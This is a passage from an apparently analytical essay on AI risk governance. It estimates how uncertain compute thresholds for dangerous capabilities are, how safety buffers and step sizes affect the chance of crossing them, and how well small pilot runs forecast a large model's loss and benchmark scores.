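A model's abilities can also change after testing. This change can be measured as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how much more training compute an unimproved model would need to match the improved model's score. In a talk at Anthropic in September 2023, Davidson summarised work using this measure, which found that single improvements in prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps) were often worth more than 5 times the training compute in a particular domain, and sometimes more than 20 times.

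These improvements take little compute. Fine-tuning often uses less than 1% of the original training compute, and better prompts or scaffolding may need no training. If a dangerous capability required 10 units of compute with a plain model, an improvement equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would bring it within reach of a 2-unit model that had already passed its tests. Combining several improvements could produce a larger gain, though their effects may overlap, and an improvement that helps with mathematics may not help with laboratory work.

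Reasoning models suggest that a larger package of improvements can be worth more than the single gains Davidson described. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but were 22 ECI points apart. The AI Futures Project converts between ECI and effective compute by assuming that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds the same number of points, and that the index currently rises 15 points a year. At that rate, 22 points is about eighteen months of progress, or about 25 times the effective compute if effective compute grows ninefold a year, and about 43 times if it grows thirteenfold, as Kwa's assumptions imply. The conversion is rough, and RL was probably not the only thing that changed between the two models.

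Longer reasoning also uses compute each time someone runs the model, and a count of training operations leaves this out. Davidson considers the possibility that the first AI able to automate research would have to run a thousand times to match one second of human thought. A tester with a small budget would miss an ability like this that a well-funded user could get from the same model. The compute threshold therefore depends partly on how much users are willing to spend.

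### Why fixed FLOP figures age

Better algorithms and data reduce the compute that a capability needs, but estimates of the pace vary. Epoch AI's direct approach started from an estimate of 2.5-fold a year, based on computer vision, with an 80% interval of about 1.8-fold to 6-fold. Patel and Han measured public pretraining methods and found 1.9-fold a year. Kwa's model assumes fivefold a year for software as a whole in early 2026.

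Suppose a capability needs 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP today. After three years it would need about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> at the pace Patel and Han measured, but only 8 × 10<sup>23</sup> at Kwa's. At Kwa's pace, a model could have the capability while using less than a tenth of the compute that triggers the EU's presumption.

At the same time, as training budgets grow, more models exceed any fixed compute threshold. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that between 103 and 306 released models will exceed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will exceed 10<sup>26</sup>. Regulators could therefore supervise many models well behind the frontier but miss an efficient model below the threshold.

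The same study considers thresholds defined relative to the largest training run at the time, which would keep regulators' attention on the leading developers. However, such a threshold rises as the largest run grows, while the compute needed for a given dangerous capability falls. Regulators could use it to identify models near the frontier, but they would need other evidence to tell which ones are dangerous.

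Automated research could make the figures go out of date much faster. Davidson thinks there is a real possibility that AI able to do all of a developer's research would speed up software progress tenfold, from 0.4 orders of magnitude a year to four. A FLOP threshold could then be wrong by a factor of 10,000 within a year. Davidson thinks the strongest objection is that many experiments take weeks or months of computing, and extra researchers could not entirely avoid that delay.

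### Combining the errors

Errors in a compute threshold multiply, so on a logarithmic scale they add. If they are independent, some will probably be too high while others are too low, and they partly cancel. Suppose that each error could move the estimate up or down by a factor *f<sub>i</sub>*, at the same level of confidence, and that the errors are roughly bell-shaped on the logarithmic scale. The combined factor *f* is then given by:

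$$(\log f)^2 = \sum_i (\log f_i)^2$$

The following example applies this to a developer estimating the threshold a year ahead. The first range is assumed and lies near the middle of the 5-fold to 100-fold range derived from Kwa's model. The other ranges come from Davidson's talk and the two rates of improvement above.

| Source of error | Range | Factor either way | Logarithm (base 10), squared |
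|---|---|---|---|
| Which level of ability counts | 25-fold | 5 | 0.49 |
| Gain from tools, prompting and fine-tuning | 5 to 20 | 2 | 0.09 |
| A year of better algorithms and data | 1.9 to 5 | 1.6 | 0.04 |

The squares add up to 0.62. The square root is 0.79, which corresponds to a factor of about 6 either way, so the top of the range is about 38 times the bottom. For an outsider who knows the last model's compute only to within a factor of 3, the added error raises that ratio to about 70.

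The largest error accounts for most of the range. Knowing both post-training gains and algorithmic progress exactly would narrow the range only from a factor of 38 to a factor of 25. Halving the largest error on a logarithmic scale, from a factor of 5 to about 2.2, would narrow the range to a factor of about 10.

Assuming the errors are independent is optimistic, however, because someone who underestimates what RL can do may underestimate both the gain after training and the next year's progress. If all three errors pointed the same way, the factors would multiply to 16 in either direction, so the range would span a factor of about 250.

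### What a harmless model rules out

Testing a model that lacks the capability rules out the lower part of the range. If the threshold was thought to be between 2 and 20 units of compute and a 5-unit model lacks the capability, the threshold must be between 5 and 20. The uncertainty falls from a factor of 10 to a factor of 4, and the probability assigned to thresholds below 5 units moves to the remaining range.

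Cotra applied this correction gradually. The forecast gave almost no probability to requirements below 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, the compute used for the game-playing system AlphaStar. Cotra reasoned that if so little compute were enough, a company would already have built transformative AI. The penalty weakened between 10<sup>23</sup> and 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP, and there was none above that. This removed about 30% of the probability from the lifetime hypothesis, 10% from the short-horizon one, and less than 5% from each of the others.

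Finding that a model is harmless narrows the range much less when most of the range lies far above that model's training compute. The largest runs now exceed 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. Multiplying that by the 44-fold improvement that Patel and Han found gives at least 4 × 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP in roughly 2020 terms, which is still below the median of Cotra's lowest hypothesis.

The result also applies only to the model as tested. If later tools give the 5-unit model a fivefold gain, it will perform like a 25-unit model, which is above the original range. Developers therefore have to repeat the test when methods improve, even if the model stays the same.

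### The case for following capability instead

The AI Futures Project argues that measured capability now gives better evidence than comparisons with the brain, and its own forecasting record offers some support. Its *AI 2027* scenario, published in April 2025, predicted the pace of progress in detail, and by mid-2026 the project judged that actual progress was at 70–90% of that pace. If the scenario had assumed ninefold annual growth in effective compute, that shortfall would be an error of less than a factor of two per year. The forecasters graded themselves, but an error of that size is far smaller than the spread of the brain-based estimates.

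The group also found that time horizons, uplift and revenue gave similar dates for the Automated Coder. This agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the forecasters chose many of the parameters by judgement and acknowledge that they may have favoured values that confirmed their views. METR notes that one parameter in the 2025 model, which controls whether time horizons grow faster than exponentially, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The mid-2026 update acknowledges that the milestone may not correspond to any finite time horizon.

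The trend in a measured ability can be quite regular even when it is unclear at what level the ability becomes dangerous. Measuring capability directly removes much of the error from algorithms and post-training, since the score already includes their effects so far. But in the worked example, those two errors were each smaller than the error from disagreement over which level of ability counts as dangerous. A developer that tracks benchmark scores still has to decide at what score to stop.

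## How much warning does a step of a given size leave?

A step size and a range for the threshold are enough to calculate the chance that the next model will cross it. The calculations below are illustrations, because nobody knows the true distribution of the threshold for any dangerous capability.

### The chance of crossing in one step

Suppose the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere within some distance above the present model, measured in orders of magnitude. If the range is *W* orders of magnitude wide and the next step covers *s* of them, the chance of crossing is:

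$$P(\text{cross}) = \frac{s}{W} \qquad (s \le W)$$

If the threshold lies between 1 and 100 times the present model's compute, *W* is 2. A tenfold step covers one order of magnitude, so it has a 50% chance of crossing the threshold. A 3.2-fold step covers half an order of magnitude and has a 25% chance, and a doubling covers about 0.3 orders and has a 15% chance.

If the step crosses the threshold, the threshold could have been anywhere along it, so the new model overshoots by *s*/2 on average. For a tenfold step, that is half an order of magnitude, or 3.2 times the threshold. At fivefold growth a year, compute takes almost nine months to grow by a factor of 3.2, so the developer would first test a model above the threshold almost nine months too late on average.

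Economists use the same formula for climate change. In the main case in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change* (Lemoine and Traeger, 2012), the climate changes irreversibly at an unknown threshold, which is equally likely to be anywhere between the highest temperature so far and 4.27°C of warming. The chance of crossing the threshold is the rise in temperature divided by the remaining range. From the model's starting point of about 0.7°C, a rise of 0.1°C has a 3% chance of crossing it. If the world reaches 3.27°C without crossing it, the same rise has a 10% chance.

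Risk grows in the same way with AI models. In the 100-fold range, four successive 3.2-fold steps have a 25%, 33%, 50% and 100% chance of crossing the threshold, each assuming that the earlier steps were safe. The last figure is 100% because we assume the threshold is somewhere in the range. Lemoine and Traeger point out that any probability placed on levels nobody ever reaches can represent the chance that there is no threshold.

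A possible tipping point makes the best policy in their model more cautious. The near-term carbon tax rises by up to 45%, and peak warming falls by up to half a degree. This is partly because extra emissions make crossing the tipping point more likely and can leave the world less able to cope if it does cross.

The model assumes that the planner notices a crossing immediately and that the threshold is fixed, but a compute threshold falls as methods improve.

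### When the best guess is a factor of ten

A developer may think the threshold is more likely to lie in some parts of the range than in others. Suppose its best guess is 10 times the present model's compute, with a normal (bell-shaped) distribution around that guess and a standard deviation of 0.5 orders of magnitude. The previous section's worked example gave an uncertainty of a factor of 6 either way, which corresponds to about this standard deviation if the factor describes a 90% range.

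The developer also knows that the present model is below the threshold. This rules out the 2.3% of the distribution below that model's compute, and the rest has to be scaled up to make 100%. The chance that a step of *s* orders of magnitude crosses is then:

$$P(s) = \frac{\Phi\!\left(\frac{s-1}{0.5}\right) - \Phi(-2)}{1 - \Phi(-2)}$$

Here Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. For a tenfold step, the fraction is (0.500 − 0.023) / 0.977, or 49%.

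| Step | Months at fivefold annual growth | Chance of crossing | Average position if it crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 5 | 6% | 1.3 times the threshold |
| 3.2-fold | 9 | 14% | 1.6 times the threshold |
| 10-fold | 17 | 49% | 2.3 times the threshold |

The 3.2-fold step is half as long as the tenfold step on a logarithmic scale but has less than a third of the risk, because the threshold probably lies at higher compute. However, the developer needs two 3.2-fold steps to match the tenfold increase. If the first model is below the threshold, the second step has a 41% chance of crossing it. The chance of crossing in one of the two steps is 1 − (0.86 × 0.59), or 49%, the same as for a single tenfold step.

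Doublings show the same pattern more gradually. The first has a 6% chance of crossing the threshold, the second 14%, the third 27% and the fourth 41%. A developer with a reassuring record of three safe doublings therefore faces its highest risk so far on the next one.

Small steps are much safer when the developer knows the threshold well. With a standard deviation of 0.25 instead of 0.5, the chance of crossing in one 3.2-fold step falls from 14% to 2%. With a standard deviation of 1, it rises to 18%. The chance for a tenfold step stays between 41% and 50% in all these cases, because the step ends at the developer's best guess of the threshold. The accuracy of that guess matters at least as much. If the developer should have centred the distribution on 3.2 times the present compute rather than ten times, a 3.2-fold step has a 41% chance of crossing.

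### What smaller steps can change

Smaller steps reduce how far the first model to cross the threshold overshoots it, but not the chance of crossing by the time compute has grown tenfold. With an intermediate stop at 3.2-fold, the first model to cross uses 1.7 times the threshold compute on average, rather than 2.3 times. That is about four months of growth past the threshold, rather than six.

The smaller overshoot is useful only if going further past the threshold does more harm. *Threatening Thresholds?* (Diekert, 2015) studies people who share a natural resource that collapses if they use too much of it. The loss is the same however far they exceed the limit, and they get no warning as they approach it. Diekert compares this to walking towards a cliff in the dark, where there is no point in splitting a given distance into several steps. The best policy is to increase use at most once,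 then stay at the new level if it proves safe. The increase worth risking is smaller when the level already known to be safe is more valuable.

Diekert contrasts this with an earlier model in which firms add capacity to serve a market of unknown size. Gradual expansion is best in that model because building far too much is very costly. Many AI risks seem closer to that case. For example, an AI system slightly past the threshold for helping amateurs make a weapon would probably do less damage than one far past it. But if the danger is a permanent loss of human control, a small overshoot may be as bad as a large one.

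Smaller steps also give the developer more models to test, which helps if danger is visible in advance. Suppose that a model within a factor of 3.2 of the threshold shows warning signs, that tests detect them 80% of the time, and that the developer stops whenever they do. Under the normal distribution above, going straight to ten times the present compute has a 38% chance of crossing the threshold, because the present model shows warning signs only if the threshold is within 3.2 times its compute. If the developer first trains and tests a model with 3.2 times the present compute, the chance of crossing the threshold by ten times falls to 10%.

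The improvement depends on how far below the threshold the warning signs appear. If they appear only within a factor of 2 of it, a developer taking 3.2-fold steps can skip the whole range in which tests would detect them, and its chance of crossing the threshold rises to 29%. If tests detect nothing, or the developer ignores the results, the chance returns to 49%.

### When nobody notices the crossing

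A developer may also cross the threshold without knowing. *Acting in the Darkness* (Guillouet and Martimort, 2026) models a tipping point that nobody can observe being crossed. Crossing it does no immediate harm, but a catastrophe can then happen at any time, at a constant rate. The only evidence of a crossing is therefore whether the catastrophe has happened yet.

That evidence builds up slowly. Suppose a step had an even chance of crossing the threshold, and that crossing it would lead to a catastrophe at a rate of 10% a month. After one uneventful month, there is still a 48% chance that the step crossed the threshold. After an uneventful year, the chance is 23%. A developer that takes another large step every few months will therefore learn little from the lack of a catastrophe since the last one.

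Guillouet and Martimort find that the best policy is cautious while the tipping point may still lie ahead, and less cautious once the decision-maker is almost sure of having passed it. This follows from their assumption that going further does not increase the danger. Relaxing caution in this way would be a bad rule for AI if a more capable model could do more damage.

Tankov (2025) considers climate policy when people receive a noisy signal that they have crossed a tipping point. The best policy alternates between strong and weak phases as the perceived risk rises and falls. The model assumes people are reluctant to cut emissions before the tipping point, much as developers may be reluctant to stop before they have evidence of danger. A developer relying on noisy tests might likewise do better to pause and resume than to slow down steadily.

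### How large a safety buffer has to be

Developers can allow for these uncertainties by setting an alarm below the threshold. For example, a developer might act when a model reaches the test score it expects at a tenth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold, which gives a safety buffer of a factor of ten.

Part of the buffer disappears because tests happen at intervals. A model that scores just below the alarm level may have almost a full interval of further growth before the next test. Tests also miss abilities that better prompting, tools or fine-tuning would bring out. Finally, the score may be too low by chance. These add up on a logarithmic scale, so the factors multiply:

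$$B \ge I \times G \times M$$

*B* is the buffer and *I* is the growth in effective compute between tests. *G* is the gain from better elicitation, expressed as an equivalent increase in compute, and *M* is the measurement error in the same terms.

Suppose a developer tests at every doubling, expects a fivefold gain from better elicitation, and thinks its scores could be off by a factor of 1.5. It needs a buffer of 2 × 5 × 1.5, or 15. If effective compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about twenty months to grow by a factor of 15, so the alarm has to go off for models the developer could train about twenty months before reaching the threshold. At ninefold annual growth, that lead time is about fifteen months.

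Testing twice as often, at every 1.4-fold increase, would reduce the buffer only to about 11, and even continuous testing would leave it at 7.5. Reducing the elicitation gain from 5 to 2 would cut the original buffer to 6, so this developer would benefit more from trying harder to bring out what its models can do than from testing more often.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023) wrote part of this gain into the threshold. It counted a model as having a dangerous capability if the model could acquire it through post-training techniques costing less than 1% of its total training cost. Testers who apply the best known techniques then have to leave room only for techniques invented later. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) recommends tracking how quickly the gain from the best techniques grows, partly to help developers decide how large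 their buffers should be. A buffer also has to last as long as people use the model, and for a model with published weights that period has no obvious end.

The inequality assumes that the developer can respond immediately. If new security measures take three months to install and training continues at the usual pace, effective compute grows by at least another factor of 1.5, and the buffer has to be about 22 instead of 15. A developer that pauses training while it installs them does not need the extra margin. The inequality also covers the worst case. On average, the next test comes half an interval after a model passes the alarm level, so a developer willing to accept some risk could use a smaller buffer.

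With a large buffer, a weaker model will trigger the alarm, so the developer may act long before there is any danger. A large buffer is also useless for a capability that appears abruptly, because no test score can serve as the alarm if models with a fifteenth of the necessary compute show no trace of the ability.

The calculation can also go out of date if progress speeds up. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lets the company test more often or move its alert level when the buffer no longer seems adequate.

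### Going more slowly

The probability model does not account for time, so two 3.2-fold steps have the same combined chance of crossing the threshold whether the developer takes them a week or a year apart. Slower growth can still raise or lower the risk.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risks from step risks. A state risk accumulates the longer people remain in a vulnerable situation, like the risk of an asteroid strike. A step risk comes from a transition, such as the creation of the first superintelligent AI. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) applies this distinction to delaying that transition, which gives people more time to make it safer but leaves them exposed to other dangers for longer. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of the book, Bostrom thought the state risks before advanced AI were low compared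 with the step risk from AI.

The economist Li Gan turned the distinction into a model of AI development. In Gan (2026), *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, state hazard accumulates for every month that a lab operates a model of a given capability, and step hazard for every unit of capability it gains. Without safety research, the total hazard *H* as capability *F* rises from 0 to 1 is:

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

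Here *h* is the state hazard per month, *k* is the step hazard per unit of capability, and *Ḟ* is the speed of progress. The probability of catastrophe is 1 − e<sup>−*H*</sup>. Speed affects only the state hazard term, so step hazard depends on how far the lab goes, not how fast. If the two kinds of hazard contribute equally to a 75% chance of catastrophe, halving the speed raises the chance to 87.5%.

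Slower progress reduces the total risk only if people use the time to make later models safer. Gan represents this with a stock of safety knowledge that reduces both kinds of hazard. The main scenario takes its risk figures from the AI Futures Project, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if development takes eighteen months at full speed. A year's pause at the start reduces this to 40%, but that reduction is an assumption, because Gan set the productivity of safety research to produce it.

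In one plan, the lab devotes all its compute to safety research for a year, then follows its original development path a year late. Its compute keeps growing during the pause, so it can follow the old path with an eighth of its compute instead of half and use the rest for more safety research. The plan reduces the chance of catastrophe to 8%, even if safety research is only 69% as productive as in the main scenario. If productivity is below 69%, the plan no longer keeps the monthly risk under Gan's limit.

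Safety research can increase without slowing progress. In a companion model, Gan (2026), *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, a lab moves compute from its customers to safety research without changing the date of any capability advance, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 51%. Another companion paper, Gan (2026), *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures how much hazard an extra month of development removes. The extra month can also add hazard, for example when there is state hazard but no step hazard, and safety knowledge grows too slowly to make up for the longer exposure.

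A pause can also make the next step larger. Gan (2026) points out in *Agreements Have a Clock* that step hazard stops during a pause while state hazard continues. But the stock of computing keeps growing, and in Gan's scenario it doubles every six months. After a two-year pause, a lab would have sixteen times as much computing and, without a limit, could take a much larger step than before.

The percentages depend on judgements about risk, and Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risks of 5 to 10%, far below the scenario's 75%. The main scenario also assumes that a month of safety research at a given share of computing is equally productive at every level of capability, and that its results carry over fully to later models. Under these assumptions, a lab can learn as much from a weak model as from one just below a dangerous threshold. If researchers need to study systems close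 to the threshold, these figures overstate the value of an early pause and understate the value of stopping at an intermediate model.

### Speed limits that respond to evidence

In several of the tipping-point models, people can learn where a threshold lies only by pushing the system to a level it has not reached before. *A class of singular control problems with tipping points* (2025) describes a manager who draws on a natural reserve that may collapse if it falls below an unknown level. While the reserve stays above its previous minimum, the manager does not risk crossing the threshold but learns nothing about where it is. AI developers can also learn about their threshold by improving their tests and studying existing models, without training a larger one.

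*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that learns both by scaling up a technology and by waiting. The technology may turn out to be good or bad, and the firm chooses how far to scale it up but cannot reverse an increase. The firm is more willing to take risks than society would like, because it captures an outsized share of the gains or does not bear all the harm.

They propose an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the technology's scale at each date that depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The firm may stay below the cap but may not exceed it.

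Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better guaranteed result when the regulator does not know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. In the worst case, the firm knows nothing that the regulator does not, so the regulator can do no better than choose the scale directly. If the firm knows more and stays below the cap, society cannot be worse off on average, because a firm that likes risk more than society does has found a reason for caution. They also prove that, if the technology can take only a finite number of levels, every other policy with the same guarantee is one the regulator could later have reason to abandon, while this one is not.

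The normal distribution above gives a rough idea of how such a limit might adapt. Suppose a regulator accepts a 10% chance of crossing the threshold at each step and uses no evidence except whether the last model was safe, which is a simpler rule than Koh and Sanguanmoo's. The first step could be up to 2.6-fold, the second 1.5-fold and the third 1.3-fold. If compute grew fivefold a year, the longest allowed interval between models would shrink from seven months to three and then to two. The regulator could allow larger steps again if tests showed that the threshold was further away than expected.

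The proofs depend on several assumptions that may not hold for AI. The firm has to know at least as much as the regulator and want broadly the same things, apart from its greater appetite for risk. The model has only one firm, so it does not cover a race in which a developer speeds up because it fears a rival. It also assumes that harm from a bad technology increases smoothly with scale, which poorly describes a capability that appears suddenly. The regulator must be able to observe the technology's scale, and for AI a limit on raw compute would not cap effective compute. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where to set the limits, who should decide, and how to enforce them.

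## Can small pilot runs show what a large run will do?

Before taking a tenfold step, a developer can forecast the results by training a series of much smaller models with the same methods, plotting their results against compute, and extending the curve to the planned size. In the bell-curve example above, reducing the standard deviation of the threshold from 0.5 to 0.25 orders of magnitude cut the chance of crossing it in a 3.2-fold step from 14% to 2%. A standard deviation of 0.25 corresponds to a 90% range of about a factor of 2.6 in compute either way, so a forecast has to be roughly that accurate to be as useful. The developer also has to know which result would be dangerous.

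### Predicting loss

Pilot runs predict pretraining loss well. Researchers use them to estimate the floor, amplitude and exponent in the scaling law, then use the law to calculate the loss at the large run's compute. OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss this way from runs that each used at most 1/10,000 of GPT-4's compute.

A more recent example is Delphi, an open series of language models from the Marin Project. *Meta Models* (2026) describes 81 pilot runs using between 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, followed by seven larger runs, the largest of which used 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. According to FriendliAI's *About Delphi*, the forecast the team registered in advance was within 0.2% of the largest model's final loss. With the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues found, a 0.2% error in loss is equivalent to an error of about 4% in compute. The equivalent compute error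 would be larger near the loss floor, where extra compute changes the loss less.

The accuracy of a forecast depends partly on the formula used. On the seven larger Delphi runs, the team's own forecasts were off by an average of 0.018, in the same units as log-perplexity. The Chinchilla law, a standard formula, was off by 0.149 when fitted to the pilot runs, about eight times as much. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) used the 245 runs behind the original Chinchilla study and fitted curves only to models of up to 4 billion parameters. The average error for larger models was 0.8% or 1.3%, depending on the formula, which is equivalent to a factor of 1.2 or 1.3 in compute by the same conversion.

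Forecast errors also grow with the size of the extrapolation. Suppose the true exponent is 0.05 and the developer's estimate is off by 0.005. Over a tenfold extrapolation, this shifts the predicted loss by 1.2%, as much as changing compute by a factor of about 1.3. Over a 10,000-fold extrapolation, it shifts the predicted loss by 4.7%, equivalent to a factor of 2.5 in compute. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) adds that uncertainty about the floor makes the forecast even less certain, and that a change in the data or the training method can alter the curve.

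Very small pilot runs are also harder to forecast from because of hyperparameters, the settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found in *Small-Scale Experiments* that small models are much more sensitive to these settings than large ones. With models of 4 to 34 million parameters, they saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each size, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Even with careful tuning, separate samples of runs gave very different estimates of the floor, which largely determines a long-range forecast. They trust their curves over about one order of magnitude, but not much further.

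### The dispute over sudden abilities

Researchers disagree about why scores on some tests jump while loss falls smoothly. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which larger models have, smaller models lack, and nobody could have predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores. The following year Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues argued that many of these jumps come from how researchers measure performance. A test that gives no credit for a nearly correct answer hides gradual improvement, and a test with few questions cannot detect a low success rate.

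In the earlier example of a task with ten independent steps, both effects appear when success rates are low. A model that gets each step right 20% of the time completes the task about once in ten million attempts. At 50% per step, it succeeds about once in a thousand. Both models would probably score zero on a 200-question test, even though the second is far better. Measuring success on each step would reveal the improvement.

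In principle, this makes sudden abilities easier to predict, but they are still sudden for someone who needs the whole task done. A person following a ten-step recipe for a weapon gets little help from a model that usually fails at step four. The forecaster therefore has to find a measure that improves gradually and then work out what it implies about performance on the whole task. Some jumps may also be real. One later study found that abilities become predictable only once pretraining loss has fallen below a certain level.

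Even scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on a dozen well-known benchmarks. They first measured the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this probability was strongly correlated with compute for about 90% of the questions. The share fell to 40% when they compared the correct answer only with the other options, and it fell again when they marked each answer as right or wrong.

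Scores are hard to forecast because whether a model gets a question right depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the most likely wrong answer 1%, while a larger model gives them 3% and 4%. The larger model gives the correct answer a higher probability but gets the question wrong. A good forecast would have to predict the probabilities of the wrong answers too, and those fluctuate as models grow.

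### Two-step forecasts

One common approach is to predict loss from compute, then accuracy from loss. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used it to forecast the scores of two models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The 16 pilot models had between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, and together used less than 1% of the two larger models' compute. At that ratio, pilots for a $500 million run would cost about $5 million.

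For each test, Bhagia and colleagues first fitted the loss on the correct answers, *L*, to the number of parameters *N* and training tokens *D*:

$$L(N,D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E$$

They then fitted an S-curve that converts this loss into accuracy:

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{a}{1 + e^{-k(L-L_0)}} + b$$

Here *a* and *b* set the range of the curve, *L*<sub>0</sub> is its midpoint, and *k* is its steepness. Accuracy stays near chance while the loss is high, rises quickly as the loss falls past *L*<sub>0</sub>, and then levels off.

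On four of the eight tests, the forecasts were within about 2 percentage points for both models. On the other four, the average error was 6.9 points. Comparing the two models' actual scores gives a rough way to convert these errors into compute. The 13-billion-parameter model used 2.4 times as much compute as the smaller one and scored 2.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so an error of 0.6 points on that test is equivalent to a factor of about 1.2 in compute. The table applies the same calculation to all the forecasts for the smaller model.

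| Test | Forecast | Actual | Error in points | Equivalent factor of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 48.4 | 49.0 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| HellaSwag | 82.5 | 81.3 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Social IQa | 58.7 | 59.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| PIQA | 81.2 | 82.0 | 0.8 | 2.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 75.7 | 72.6 | 3.1 | 6 |
| ARC-Easy | 76.6 | 84.6 | 8.0 | 16 |
| ARC-Challenge | 51.5 | 61.9 | 10.4 | 130 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.2 | 49.4 | 5.2 | – |

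OpenBookQA has no factor because the larger model scored slightly lower. The largest factors are probably overestimates, since accuracy may have risen faster at lower compute than it did between these two models. Four forecasts meet the target of a factor of 2.6, while at least two of the others have errors that may be as large as a tenfold step. On both ARC tests the forecast was too low, which is the more dangerous error because the finished model would be more capable than its developer expected.

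The choice of tests also makes the method look better than it is. Bhagia and colleagues left out two tests on which the pilot models' scores did not rise steadily with scale. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably.

### Predicting accuracy directly

In the second step, any error in the predicted loss adds to the error in converting loss to accuracy. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, therefore skip the loss and fit accuracy *Q* to compute *C*:

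$$-\ln Q = \frac{A}{C^{\alpha}}$$

Suppose that each tenfold increase in compute halves the negative logarithm of the success rate. If one model scores 6%, the next three, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, would score 25%, 50% and 71%. The curve is smooth and a developer could forecast each score, but the first tenfold increase still separates a model that almost always fails from one that succeeds a quarter of the time.

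Krajewski and colleagues trained 130 models and fitted the formula to those that used up to 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP. Across twelve benchmarks, the formula's average error for larger models was 2.0 points. The largest error was 5.6 points, on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In a separate comparison, the direct method had an average error of 1.5 points, compared with 4.4 and 4.7 for two versions of the two-step method. The two-step curves often fitted the pilot models better, so a close fit to small models is weak evidence that a forecast will be accurate.

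However, the largest model had only 6.7 times the compute of the largest pilot. According to Krajewski and colleagues, OpenAI predicted GPT-4's success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from runs with at most 1/1,000 of GPT-4's compute. But OpenAI predicted an average, and performance on individual problems sometimes got worse with scale.

Pilot runs also have to use the same training data as the large run. When Krajewski and colleagues trained on general web text instead of a mixture that included code and mathematics, scores on general questions still followed the formula, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance. A developer that adds laboratory protocols to the training data of its large run therefore can't rely on pilots trained without them.

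### When every small model scores zero

Krajewski and colleagues fitted their curves only to models that scored at least 5 points above chance, because lower scores were too noisy. For a dangerous capability, there may be no such models. If every pilot scores zero, many curves fit the results equally well, including one that stays at zero for several more generations and one that rises steeply in the next.

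Charlie Snell and colleagues suggested a way around this in 2024. They fine-tuned smaller models on different amounts of data from the task and fitted a curve relating their scores to the amount of data. A model that fails the task may succeed after a little fine-tuning, and the amount it needs gives an indication of how close the ability is.

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, make the test easier instead of training the model further. They give a model part of a worked solution, or let a stronger model influence which words it chooses. The amount of help is the hint level *H*, which is zero for the original test. With enough help even weak models score above zero, and scores rise smoothly both with more help and with more compute. The researchers fit a single curve to all these results:

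$$\text{Accuracy} = \max\big(F,\; L + (A-L)\,\sigma(\beta_1 C + \beta_2 H + \beta_3)\big)$$

*C* is the logarithm of compute, and *σ* is an S-curve that rises from 0 to 1. *L* and *A* are the lower and upper limits of the curve, and *F* is the score that models get before the ability appears. The ratio of *β*<sub>2</sub> to *β*<sub>1</sub> converts an amount of help into the increase in compute that would improve the score equally. Setting *H* to zero gives a forecast for the original test.

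On GSM8K, the Delphi models scored close to zero until about 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP, but the 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP model got 25.9% right. An ordinary curve fitted to models of up to 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP gave a forecast 12 points too low. The hinted curve was within 3 points, though it was fitted only to models of up to 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP, a thousandth of the target model's compute. If accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of compute, by about 23 points over the last tenfold increase, an error of 12 points corresponds to a factor of 3.3 in compute, and an error of 3 points to a factor of about 1.3.

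Across several model families and three benchmarks, hints reduced the median prediction error from 21 points to 4.3. In one case, the ordinary curve, fitted to the two smallest models in a family, predicted a score of almost 100% on a hard mathematics test for a model that scored 12%.

At most sizes, the best Delphi forecasts averaged several runs with different random starting points. With one run at each size, the average error rose from 3.3 points to 10.2. The most accurate version also needed a stronger model to supply the help, and a developer at the frontier may not have one.

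### Adding reinforcement learning

All these forecasts concern either pretraining or a finished family of models, but much of the recent progress came from RL. Pilots for a frontier model need to include both pretraining and RL, and the best balance between them changes with scale, as it did in the chess experiments by Shen and colleagues. Their fitted curves closely matched the measured results, but only within the range of sizes they had trained.

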